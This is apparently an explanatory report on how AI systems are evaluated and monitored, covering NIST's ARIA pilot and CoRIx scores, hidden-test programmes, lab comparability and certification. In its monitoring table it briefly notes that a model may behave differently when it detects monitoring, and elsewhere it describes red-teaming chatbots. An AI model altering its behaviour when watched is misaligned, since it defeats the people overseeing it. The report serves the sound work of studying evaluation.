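Suppose a meal-planning chatbot gives an unsafe recipe 5 per cent of the time when a user with a nut allergy mentions it, and 40 per cent of the time when they don't. The laboratory's prompts always mention the allergy, so the measured rate is 5 per cent. If a quarter of real users forget to mention it, the rate rises to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 40, or about 14 per cent. But people with allergies often read the ingredients before they cook. If they catch nine in ten of the unsafe recipes, only about 1.4 per cent of users eat one, fewer than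 the laboratory score suggested. Without data on users, nobody can tell whether that score overstates or understates the risk.

In the CAISI report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that developers often build a model into a larger system, which benchmarks do not measure. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), one reason for the agency's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme is that test results are hard to generalise to the real world.

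### The ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications. Each application performed one or more of three tasks. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a television series without giving away the plot; in Meal Planner, it suggests meals that fit a person's diet; and in Pathfinder, it plans a trip.

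These harmless tasks stand in for more serious ones. A plot twist represents private or dangerous information, a dietary rule represents the risks of personalisation, and a travel plan represents the risk of confident false statements. Testers can therefore attack the chatbots without handling anything dangerous. However, a chatbot that keeps a plot twist secret may still reveal a medical record, so the stand-ins need their own evidence of construct validity.

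Each task has a guardrail, a rule about what the chatbot may and may not tell the user. NIST (2025) counts it as a violation if a chatbot releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to answer. NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- **Model testing** uses a fixed script, with 16 prompts in all. The three television prompts ask about *Friends* without spoilers after a certain episode, and then about two characters' love interests. The eight meal prompts ask for hamburgers and hot dogs, first for anyone and then for a vegetarian, for someone with coeliac disease and for under $50, among other conditions.
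- **Red-teaming** means that people deliberately try to make the system fail. The instructions suggest, for example, getting the travel planner to give a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards, the red teamers report how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort they needed.
- **Field testing** comes closest to ordinary use. People choose their own series, diet or trip and chat until they have what they need. They then rate the application, for instance from "unhelpful" to "helpful" on a seven-point scale, and say whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

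Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal impacts "not known ahead of time". A scripted test, by contrast, can only reveal problems that its writers thought of.

Seven annotators then read the transcripts of 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations, 964 of them about risk. Asked whether the chatbot had violated its guardrail, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question unnecessary. Annotators who considered the question could not answer it 15 per cent of the time, even with the full transcript.

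Of the definite answers, 29 per cent were yes. NIST also gives a calibrated count of 49 yes and 218 no, or 18 per cent yes. Calibration has a third sense in annotation work, where it usually means that annotators compare their judgements and agree on how to apply a question. The two counts may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. Neither figure estimates how often violations happen in ordinary use, because red teamers were trying to cause them in some of the dialogues.

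### How a measurement tree works

NIST combines these results in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which takes the form of a measurement tree. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, define such a tree as a hierarchy in which the data are the leaves and every other node summarises the nodes directly below it. If node v has children c₁ to c_m, its value is

s(v) = F_v(s(c₁), …, s(c_m))

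The designer chooses the summary function F_v, such as a mean or a maximum, and can choose a different one for each node. A reader can start from the top number and follow it down to the answers that produced it.

In CoRIx, each leaf of the scoring tree is one person's answer about one dialogue, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher means more risk. The published scores are consistent with a linear conversion, in which a helpfulness rating of 4 out of 7 becomes 5.0 and a rating of 6 becomes about 1.7. Because people give all the answers, the scores avoid the errors of language models used as graders. CoRIx first summarises the answers to each question, then combines the questions within each group (annotators or testers), and then combines the two groups within each kind of test. These steps use means, except for some field-testing steps that use medians. The overall score is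 the highest of the scores for the three kinds of test.

Greenberg and colleagues used the answers of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and annotations of 196 sessions, to produce three example trees:

| | Application A (travel) | Application B (television) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
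| Red-teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red-teaming, combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **CoRIx score** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column combines a different application with a different task. The top number in each column is the average severity of the problems people reported in the kind of test with the worst results. It is not a probability of failure, so a score of 2.88 does not mean that the travel planner fails 29 per cent of the time.

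The score also covers only part of trustworthiness. The slides in NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* include other dimensions, such as safety and fairness, but the pilot scored only validity and reliability. In the field questionnaire, people report whether they trust the application, but their answers do not count toward the score. According to the same slides, NIST did not design ARIA for certification or oversight.

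The lower rows are more informative than the top one. Application B did fairly well on the script, but its users gave middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Application C did badly on the script, yet its users were mostly content. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The first explanation would be the most worrying, since someone who doesn't know which ingredients contain gluten could be satisfied with a dangerous recipe.

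The samples are too small to decide between these explanations. Greenberg and colleagues note that Application C's high scores on the script are based on little data. The user ratings are also imprecise. If ratings of one application had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, even an average over all 19 field testers would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±1.1 points.

### What an average hides

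Suppose one system scores 0.4 on safety and 1.0 on usefulness, where 1 is best, and another scores 0.7 on both. Both have a mean of 0.7. A hospital that requires at least 0.5 on safety should reject the first system and could accept the second, but it cannot use the mean to tell them apart. The mean also weights safety and usefulness equally, which is a choice. If safety instead has weight w and usefulness has weight 1 − w, the first system scores 1 − 0.6w and the second always scores 0.7, so the first scores higher whenever w is less than 0.5.

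Taking the maximum avoids this problem. On CoRIx's risk scale, the first system scores 6 and 0 and the second scores 3 and 3, so their maximums are 6 and 3. But a third system with 0.4 on both properties would score 6 and 6, giving it the same maximum as the first system even though it is far less useful. A maximum also tends to exaggerate risk when samples are small, because it tends to select results that are too high by chance. If the true score is 3 in all three kinds of test and each measurement has an independent standard uncertainty of 0.5, the expected maximum is about 3.4.

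CoRIx takes the maximum only at the top level, so averaging at lower levels can still hide a serious problem. In model testing, Application A scored 3.00 for guardrail violations, 0.62 on another question and zero on the other three. The average, 0.72, looks reassuring despite the high score for guardrail violations.

The tree also gives questions unequal weights that nobody chose directly. In Application A's red-teaming score, half the weight is split among eight annotator questions and the other half between two tester questions. A tester's rating of how relevant the answers were therefore counts four times as much as the annotators' judgment on guardrail violations. NIST acknowledges this and intends to explore explicit weights for the questions. It matched questions to the concept of validity and reliability only after testing, but plans to do this when designing later evaluations. Choosing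 in advance would also prevent the results from influencing which questions count.

The choice between mean and median can matter as much as the weights. Application B's users gave median scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00 on five questions. CoRIx takes the median of these, which is 5.00, while their mean is 3.33. Using the mean would lower the field-testing score to 3.46 and the CoRIx score from 4.29 to 3.55. The CoRIx score would then come from red-teaming instead of field testing.

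Some questions may add little information. Annotators' scores for irrelevant content were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications in field testing, and 4.69 for all three in red-teaming. Because the chatbots are so different, these similar scores suggest that the question barely distinguishes between them. Annotators made only 65 annotations in the question's category across the whole pilot.

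CoRIx scores have no stated uncertainty yet, which is the main reason Greenberg and colleagues give for not ranking the applications. The GUM's law of propagation of uncertainty would work for the means if the leaves had known uncertainties and correlations. It fails for a maximum when two branches have close scores, because a small error can change which branch sets the result. NIST is assessing bootstrapping as one alternative. A computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the original data, recalculates the whole tree and records how much the top score varies. It would need to sample testers, keeping each tester's answers together, because one person's answers tend to be similar. The result would still exclude the uncertainty from choosing a median over a mean.

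Greenberg and colleagues also define a stricter way to compare trees. Two trees can be compared only if they have the same structure and summary functions, and one ranks above the other only if it is at least as good at every node. By this rule, neither system in the averaging example ranks above the other, which describes them more fairly than a tie at 0.7. But the rule rarely produces a ranking. If two equally good systems each have an even chance of doing better on each of 30 independent questions, the chance that one leads on all 30 is about one in 500 million.

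### An assessment that each organisation builds

NIST next set out to help other organisations design evaluations for their own purposes. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method in August, with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A TEVV-Athlon is an assessment made up of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

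Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. A breast-screening service could apply them to an AI agent that books appointments:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The service writes down what it needs to know, such as whether patients get the right appointments and whether clerks save time.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and how. The Blocks could be the share of correct bookings and the minutes a clerk spends on each letter. One Event could be a week in which clerks use the agent on real letters, with a log and a questionnaire as Tools.
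3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the Events and collects the data.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It interprets the results and asks which decisions they support. A week of routine letters, for example, would say little about how the agent copes when the database fails.

The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, considers this a strength because organisations can become good at completing an assessment without assessing the right risk. The draft also warns that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). It recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions.

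This flexibility makes results less comparable between organizations. If two hospitals define a correct booking differently, a patient group cannot use their results to find out which has the better agent. Their measurement trees would also have different structures, so they would fail Greenberg and colleagues' condition for ordering trees. A hospital can still compare two products by running both through its own TEVV-Athlon, which is the comparison it needs for a purchase. But regulators, and suppliers with many customers, need results that mean the same thing everywhere.

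Freedom to choose the tests can also inflate a system's score. Suppose a supplier could reasonably use any of five tests, the system's true score is 80 per cent on all of them, and each result has an independent standard uncertainty of 3 points. If the supplier runs all five and reports only the best result, the expected reported score is about 83.5 per cent. Setting objectives before choosing measurements, as the draft requires, makes this kind of selection harder, but only if the organisation records its choices before it sees the results. A reasonable compromise would be a small set of Events that everyone runs under a shared protocol, with local ones added. This is compatible with Marks's argument against checklists, as long as nobody treats the shared Events as the whole assessment.

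### Watching the system in use

Even a long field test ends before most of the system's working life begins. In 2025 CAISI held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues used these to define six things to monitor and to record what makes each difficult:

| What to monitor | Question | Examples of what gets in the way |
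|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check against arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Records are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Users ignore requests for feedback; little is known about who they are or what they intend |
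| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Rules change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system help people to flourish? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

These findings are evidence of what practitioners find hard, but not of how common or serious each problem is, because the report sorts people's comments and does not test any monitoring method. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

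The shortage of correct answers is a serious obstacle for a system that reads mammograms. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a month, six of whom have cancer. If the system's sensitivity falls from 82 to 70 per cent, it misses less than one extra cancer a month. The clinic would need about 58 cancer cases, or ten months of screening, before the 12-point fall equalled twice the standard uncertainty, and it would also have to wait for the diagnoses. It could notice much sooner that the system was flagging 14 per cent of women instead of 10, because that requires no diagnosis. But a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a fault in the system could cause such a change, so the clinic would have reason to investigate but would not know whether sensitivity had fallen.

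User feedback arrives faster but can be badly biased. One workshop attendee warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and 30 per cent of them respond, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. The operator receives 30 complaints and 27 favourable answers, and could conclude that more than half of its users are dissatisfied when only 10 per cent are. Following up a random sample of users would give a better estimate but cost more.

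Other obstacles affect every kind of monitoring. There are no agreed standards for methods or for reporting incidents, and attendees were unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. Detailed records of conversations help explain a failure but expose private information. Staff may use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. People can download open-weight models and run them themselves, so nobody can recall these models after release. Monitoring also costs money and requires scarce experts. Companies that compete on speed have little reason to publish their failures. The workshops left open who should monitor a system, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation.

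Monitoring data could also show which laboratory tests predict performance in use, but researchers would need to combine the developers' test results with the hospitals' outcomes. Rao and colleagues found that companies treat much of this information as proprietary, and privacy law and promises to customers can prevent them from sharing the rest.

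## Making results comparable between laboratories

Even if companies shared their test results, nobody could combine them unless a score meant the same thing in every laboratory. Two hospitals can compare the temperatures of their refrigerators because both thermometers trace back to the same reference. If one laboratory reports that a model answered 71 per cent of a benchmark's questions correctly and another reports 77 per cent, they usually have no reference to show which result is more accurate.

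### Candidates for a reference

The closest equivalent to a physical standard is a reference dataset, a collection of cases whose right answers someone has established with unusual care. Germany's PTB already supplies such data for conventional software through its TraCIM service, which covers the algorithms that process measurements. For example, a tester can check a program that fits circles to measured points by giving it points from a circle of known radius. Geometry determines the right answer, so the reference is practically exact. *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025) suggests that a scheme for AI could build on TraCIM.

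Labels for a reference set of mammograms come from biopsies and later check-ups, which are sometimes wrong about who had cancer, so the set's certificate would have to state how reliable the labels are. Suppose a panel of experts re-examines a random 200 of 2,000 cases and finds four wrong labels. The certificate could then give the share of wrong labels as 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. It would also have to describe the patients and scanners.

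Three other things could serve as part of a reference. Testers can keep their data secret, which is called sequestering. They can agree on a written protocol, or they can all measure the same frozen model, meaning one whose weights are public and never change. Each supplies some of what a traceability chain needs:

| Candidate | What it supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference dataset | Agreed right answers | Usually, an uncertainty for those answers |
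| Sequestered test data | Protection against training on the test | Outside checks, and a second laboratory that can repeat the test |
| Written protocol | A common procedure | A known value to compare results with |
| Frozen model | An object that every laboratory can measure | A correction that also works for other models |

A thermometer's calibration chain has several levels because few laboratories can afford a water cell and a platinum thermometer. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, so every laboratory can use the original and the chain can be very short. The difficulty is with the original, because nobody has established that a particular set of questions represents a known amount of scientific reasoning.

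### How leaked questions raise a score

A public benchmark also loses value with use. Developers train language models on text from much of the web, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. A model may then reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out, a problem known as contamination.

Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data. The model answers 95 per cent of the leaked questions correctly and 60 per cent of the others, so it scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 per cent. A buyer should expect only 60 per cent on new questions, yet the model would rank above a competitor that scores 64 per cent without having seen any of the questions in training.

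Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data may not be enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores.

Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions in the same style. A model may score lower on these because it saw the original questions in training or because the new ones are harder. Testers can estimate the effect of difficulty with a model that finished training before the benchmark came out, since it cannot have seen the original questions. If its score falls by 2 points on the new questions and a recent model's score falls by 9, leakage is a likely explanation for the other 7 points.

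### NIST's hidden tests

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to test models on data that their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, one aim is to stop developers from optimising for known benchmarks instead of real uses.

NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part, both voluntary. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and find out how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and find out how it compares with others using the same data, metric and scoring. NIST publishes the results with the model's name and an uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

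The programme began with three image tasks. One concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons and that researchers must tune by adjusting voltages. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the size of each test, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* contain the first scores, all from one unnamed open-source model released in autumn 2025:

| Task | Trials | Metric (lower is better) | Score and 95 per cent interval |
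|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a plot of electrical measurements shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Decide whether all the listed variants in a small region of a human genome are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

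On the genome task, the model apparently did worse than chance. The metric gives equal weight to the two kinds of error, rejecting a correct list and accepting a faulty one. If it is the average of the two rates, as its name suggests, a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.5.

The quantum dot score is harder to interpret. The model gives a probability for each of the three possibilities, and the metric is based on the squared differences between those probabilities and the experts' answer. If NIST averages the three squared differences, a useless model that always gave each possibility one-third would score 0.22 or lower, which is better than the example model's 0.27. If NIST adds them, the useless model could score as badly as 0.67, and 0.27 would be respectable. Readers therefore need the exact formula as well as the metric's name. For detection cost, which weights the two kinds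 of error differently, they also need the weights.

NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. In the first, it accepts very few outside tests and models while it practises working with other organisations. The second adds more kinds of task, the third accepts large numbers of tests and models, and the fourth continues to expand the programme as needs change. NIST eventually wants a fully automated programme with hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, but the timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

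For now, NIST warns against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new data or tasks. It thinks some generalisation may become possible with many more datasets. An analyst could then estimate how much a model's performance varies between datasets, which is not possible with only three very different tasks.

Models tested in AITE can be compared with each other because one laboratory tests them all in the same way. AITE alone does not make another laboratory's results comparable with NIST's. A hospital with its own test of genome software could compare that test with AITE by running several models through both. If the results agreed, the hospital would have some evidence that its test could be used in place of NIST's.

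As with Gray Swan's private questions, outsiders cannot check the hidden data for errors. A developer could still inflate its score by submitting many versions of a model and advertising the best result, unless NIST limits the number of submissions.

### What evaluators should fix and report

Most testing will continue to happen outside NIST, so comparability also depends on written protocols. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, but in early December 2026 NIST's list of updates from the responsible centre showed no final version.

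The International Network published its first guide in July 2026, after a meeting in Seoul, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. The guide builds on AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It does not cover how to interpret the results. Its main requests concern choices that can change a score:

| Choice | What the Network asks for | Why it matters |
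|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria and grader | The same for every model | A lenient grader raises scores |
| Prompts | The same or adapted to each model, depending on the aim | A prompt that suits one model may confuse another |
| Settings for randomness | A record and a justification | They affect how much answers vary |
| Reasoning effort | A report alongside the score | More effort usually improves results and costs more |
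| Company running the model | Its name and any known technical details | Some companies run compressed versions or limit the length of the input |
| Safeguards | A statement of whether they were on | A refusal may count as a wrong answer |
| Number of trials and how to combine them | A record of both | The best of five attempts beats the average |
| Versions of the model, benchmark and code | A record of each | An update can change the result |

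The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of what the model and the grader produced, so that others can check a surprising score.

Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. The Network calls doing this on the questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent and keeping the other 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. This stops testers from contaminating the test themselves, but it makes the result less precise. For a model with 70 per cent accuracy and one trial per question, the margin of error is about ±4 points with 500 questions and ±9 with 100. The Network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

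For many of these choices, the Network asks evaluators to record what they did but doesn't tell them what to do. Two laboratories could both follow the guide while one used low reasoning effort and the other used high. Readers could see why the scores differed but could not convert one score into the other. A thermometer procedure is stricter because it specifies the comparison itself. The Network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice, so laboratories with different budgets may run different tests.

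The Network suggests detecting badly configured models by checking that early results broadly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigating large discrepancies. This could hide errors, because evaluators who investigate only when their results differ from the developer's will miss mistakes that happen to produce agreement. In comparisons between measurement institutes, laboratories normally submit their results before they see anyone else's.

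### The Network's joint tests

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name describes the members' joint work, measurement and evaluation, rather than the goal of safety. The UK and US institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

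NIST hosted the San Diego meeting and notes that the consensus there reflected much of its own work, including the AI 800-2 draft. The similarity between the draft and the Network's guide is therefore not independent evidence that their advice is right. The US centre, CAISI, has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include developing measurement guidelines and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Other countries may hesitate to accept a centre with both tasks as a neutral reference laboratory.

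The Network's joint testing exercises resemble the comparisons in which measurement institutes send one thermometer to several laboratories in turn. Institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore led the first exercise, in November 2024. The participants tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, made-up answers and multilingual ability. They found that apparently small differences in method could change the scores.

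An open-weight model such as Llama is in one way better than a thermometer for comparing laboratories, because every laboratory can have an identical copy, while a thermometer can drift when it is shipped between them. But copies of a model can still behave differently on different equipment. According to the Network's guide, companies may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities". A commercial model that runs only on its developer's computers may also change between laboratories' tests.

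In the second exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested whether two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. They used the same models and translated a common set of prompts, but the languages, translators and human annotators differed. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the annotators sometimes disagreed with the grades a language model gave the answers.

This design is good for finding weak safeguards but less good for comparing laboratories. If a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests in French and 80 per cent in Korean, the cause could be the model, a milder Korean translation of the requests, or stricter annotators for Korean. Two laboratories would have to test the same language independently to separate these explanations. A third exercise dealt with AI agents, for which laboratories must also match the tools, the surrounding software and the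 number of steps the agent may take.

### A test of agreement

Metrologists have a standard way to decide whether two laboratories agree. If the results are x₁ and x₂, with expanded uncertainties U₁ and U₂, the normalised difference is

E_n = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

The results agree if E_n is no more than 1. Suppose the two laboratories at the start of this section report 71 ± 3 and 77 ± 3 per cent. Then

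E_n = 6/√(3² + 3²) ≈ 1.41

and they disagree. Someone who only checked whether the intervals overlapped might have missed this, because 68 to 74 and 74 to 80 meet at 74. If both laboratories had measured the same quantity and estimated their uncertainties correctly, chance would produce such a large difference only about once in 200 comparisons.

The formula assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent. If both used the same questions, an unlucky choice of questions affected both scores equally and cannot explain the difference between them. Suppose that choice contributes 2.5 points to each laboratory's 3-point uncertainty, with contributions combined as a root sum of squares. Removing it reduces each uncertainty to √(3² − 2.5²), or about 1.7 points, and raises E_n to about 2.6.

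A laboratory can also pass by reporting a large uncertainty. With uncertainties of ±5, the same two scores would give an E_n of 0.85, so the organiser of a comparison should limit how large the uncertainties may be. Agreement doesn't prove that the results are right, since two laboratories with the same faulty answer key will make the same mistake.

When two laboratories get different scores for the same model, they can look for the cause by grading each other's sets of answers. Suppose the first laboratory reports 71 per cent and the second reports 77. The second laboratory's grader gives the first laboratory's answers 76 per cent, and the first laboratory's grader gives the second's answers 72. The graders then account for 5 of the 6 points, and the remaining point comes from how the laboratories ran the model, for example with different prompts.

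A frozen model could help a laboratory find such problems before it tests anything new. If the agreed score for the frozen model is 62 ± 1.5 and the laboratory gets 58 ± 1.5, E_n is about 1.9, so something is wrong. A laboratory could correct a thermometer's later readings by the known error, but adding 4 points to every other model's score would be unsafe, because a badly formatted prompt might lower one model's score by 4 points and leave another's unchanged.

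### From test results to certificates

Inspectors face the same problem when they check a supplier's claims. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be appropriately accurate and robust, and requires suppliers to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. It does not specify how to measure accuracy, but Article 15(2) directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology authorities. This gives the measurement institutes a recognised role but does not oblige anyone to use their methods.

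Suppose a supplier declares an accuracy of 92 ± 2 per cent and an inspector measures 88 ± 3. E_n is 1.1, so the results disagree, but the supplier has not necessarily exaggerated. The inspector may have used harder cases. The two would need to agree on a dataset or sampling rule to find out.

European standards are supposed to provide more detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, a deadline they missed. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Zeuner and Couvreur, who work at Switzerland's measurement institute, METAS, argue that standards develop too slowly for AI and that covering all its uses would require too many of them.

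The rules for general-purpose models rely on a code of practice. The International Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than a flaw in the test, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test.

Since 2021, France's LNE has certified the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems, which it can do without a common benchmark. Its auditors can check, for example, whether a company keeps its test data separate from its training data. The certificate does not cover how well a particular product performs, so two certified companies could sell mammogram readers with very different sensitivities.

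Levene and Wooldridge (2023), in *Certification of Machine Learning Applications in the Context of Trustworthy AI*, want certifiers to test an AI system's components as well as check that it conforms to standards. Zeuner and Couvreur propose starting certification before the standards exist, using a list of requirements supplied by whoever pays for the test. Their 15-step scheme, still under development in 2025, examines the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and its users' competence at each of five stages, from design to disposal. Manufacturers may interpret properties such as fairness in their own way, which makes the scheme flexible but means that two products could earn the same certificate by meeting different requirements.

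Zeuner and Couvreur argue that measuring instruments would be a good first case because each has a fairly narrow purpose. They consider prior verification indispensable in legal metrology, which covers instruments such as shop scales and petrol pumps whose readings have legal or commercial consequences. They also want repeated checks after installation.

For example, a shop's scale might weigh fruit and use AI to recognise it and set the price. An inspector can check the weighing in a minute with a standard weight. To check the recognition, the inspector would need a reference collection of fruit and a legal limit on the error rate. If that limit were 1 per cent, the scale would have to identify about 300 randomly chosen items without an error to give 95 per cent confidence that it complied. The inspector might have to repeat the test whenever the manufacturer updated the model.

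## What the institutes plan to research

Inspectors do not yet have a test for checking a scale that recognises fruit. European measurement institutes, the UK's NPL (itself one of those institutes) and the US centre CAISI have each published plans for research that could supply such tests. The European institutes mainly want to know when scientists can trust a measurement that a machine-learning model helped to make. CAISI is more concerned with what tests of general-purpose models measure. NPL wants to give companies reliable ways to check the AI systems they build or buy.

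### Mathmet's ten-year roadmap

Mathmet, the European metrology network for mathematics and statistics, has 15 member institutes. *Strategic Research Agenda 2023* (Heidenreich, Bär and colleagues, 2026) sets out its plan for 2023 to 2033, revised in June 2026. The plan's main aim is to help scientists use machine learning on measured data without lowering metrology's standards. Making AI trustworthy in general is a secondary aim, and the plan concentrates on technical questions rather than legal, ethical and socio-technical ones.

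In scatterometry, for example, engineers work out the dimensions of a microscopic pattern from how it scatters light. The usual method repeatedly solves the equations of electromagnetism, which can take weeks if the engineers also want a full account of the uncertainty. A neural network could be much faster, and its developers can check its answers by simulating the light scattered from patterns whose dimensions they chose. In medicine, the European project MedalCare used computer models of the heart to create electrocardiograms for a virtual population, so researchers know which disease, if any, each virtual person has.

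The true value of a quantity is sometimes hard to obtain. Grid operators want to know their network's inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in frequency. Inertia is difficult to measure directly, so engineers are trying to estimate it with machine learning. According to Heidenreich and colleagues, unknown inertia cost the UK less than €50 million in safety margins in 2017 and €350 million in 2021. An estimate with a trustworthy uncertainty could let operators reduce those margins.

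The roadmap has four topics and two phases. These are its main milestones:

| Topic | 2023–27 | 2028–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Methods for models that estimate a number or choose a label; ways to account for errors in training data and new inputs | Generative models; models with built-in physical laws; a review of whether methods for deep networks meet metrology's requirements |
| Generalisability and robustness | Metrics and benchmark data; tests with random, systematic and hostile changes to inputs | Ways to make models more robust; models that reuse parts of older ones |
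| Explainability | Benchmark data; image-classification methods adapted to other data and to numerical estimates | Networks that are explainable by design; a review of whether explanation methods are reliable |
| Quality | Guidance on data, choice of model and training; a framework for verification and validation | Frameworks for reproducing results, for audits and for validating stated uncertainties |

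Mathmet plans to develop uncertainty methods by 2027, and only afterwards to review the methods for deep networks and build a framework for validating uncertainties. Laboratories could therefore report uncertainties for years before they have an agreed way to check them. These checks are needed early because, in the blood-pressure study, conformal prediction missed one of its targets for new patients despite its formal guarantee.

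Some of the most developed results concern errors in training data. Suppose the core of a battery cell warms by 2.0 °C for each degree at its surface. Among the training cells, the true surface temperatures have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, and the thermometer's errors have one of 0.5 °C. A straight-line model that treats the readings as exact will learn a slope of

2.0 × 1.0² / (1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.6

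because the errors spread out the readings without changing the core temperatures. That slope is the right one for users whose thermometers are equally poor. But if a user with a near-perfect thermometer tests a cell whose surface is 3 °C hotter than average, the model will put its core 4.8 °C above average instead of 6.0 °C. PTB and NPL have developed "errors-in-variables" models, which allow for the thermometer's uncertainty during training.

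Heidenreich and colleagues list progress towards all 15 short-term milestones, but some of it is limited. For eight milestones, every entry comes from one or both of two medical projects: QUMPHY, on wearable sensors, and MAIBAI, largely on mammography. One milestone is to adapt explanation methods from classification to numerical estimates, but its entry describes applying existing methods to classification. The PTB and NPL papers on errors in variables appear under two milestones. The list also omits relevant work, such as PTB's artificial Tetris images, which are benchmark data for explanations.

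Extracts from the institutes' strategies show different priorities. In 2022, PTB divided the uncertainty of a learned model into three parts: the limits of the model's fit, the quality of the data, and differences between the contexts of training, testing and use. The usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has no separate category for the third part, which covers cases such as the new patients in the blood-pressure study. PTB also wants a standard measure of explainability and reference datasets that can serve as digital standards. Italy's institute, INRiM, plans to develop new hardware for neural networks, because conventional computers use far more energy than biological networks do.

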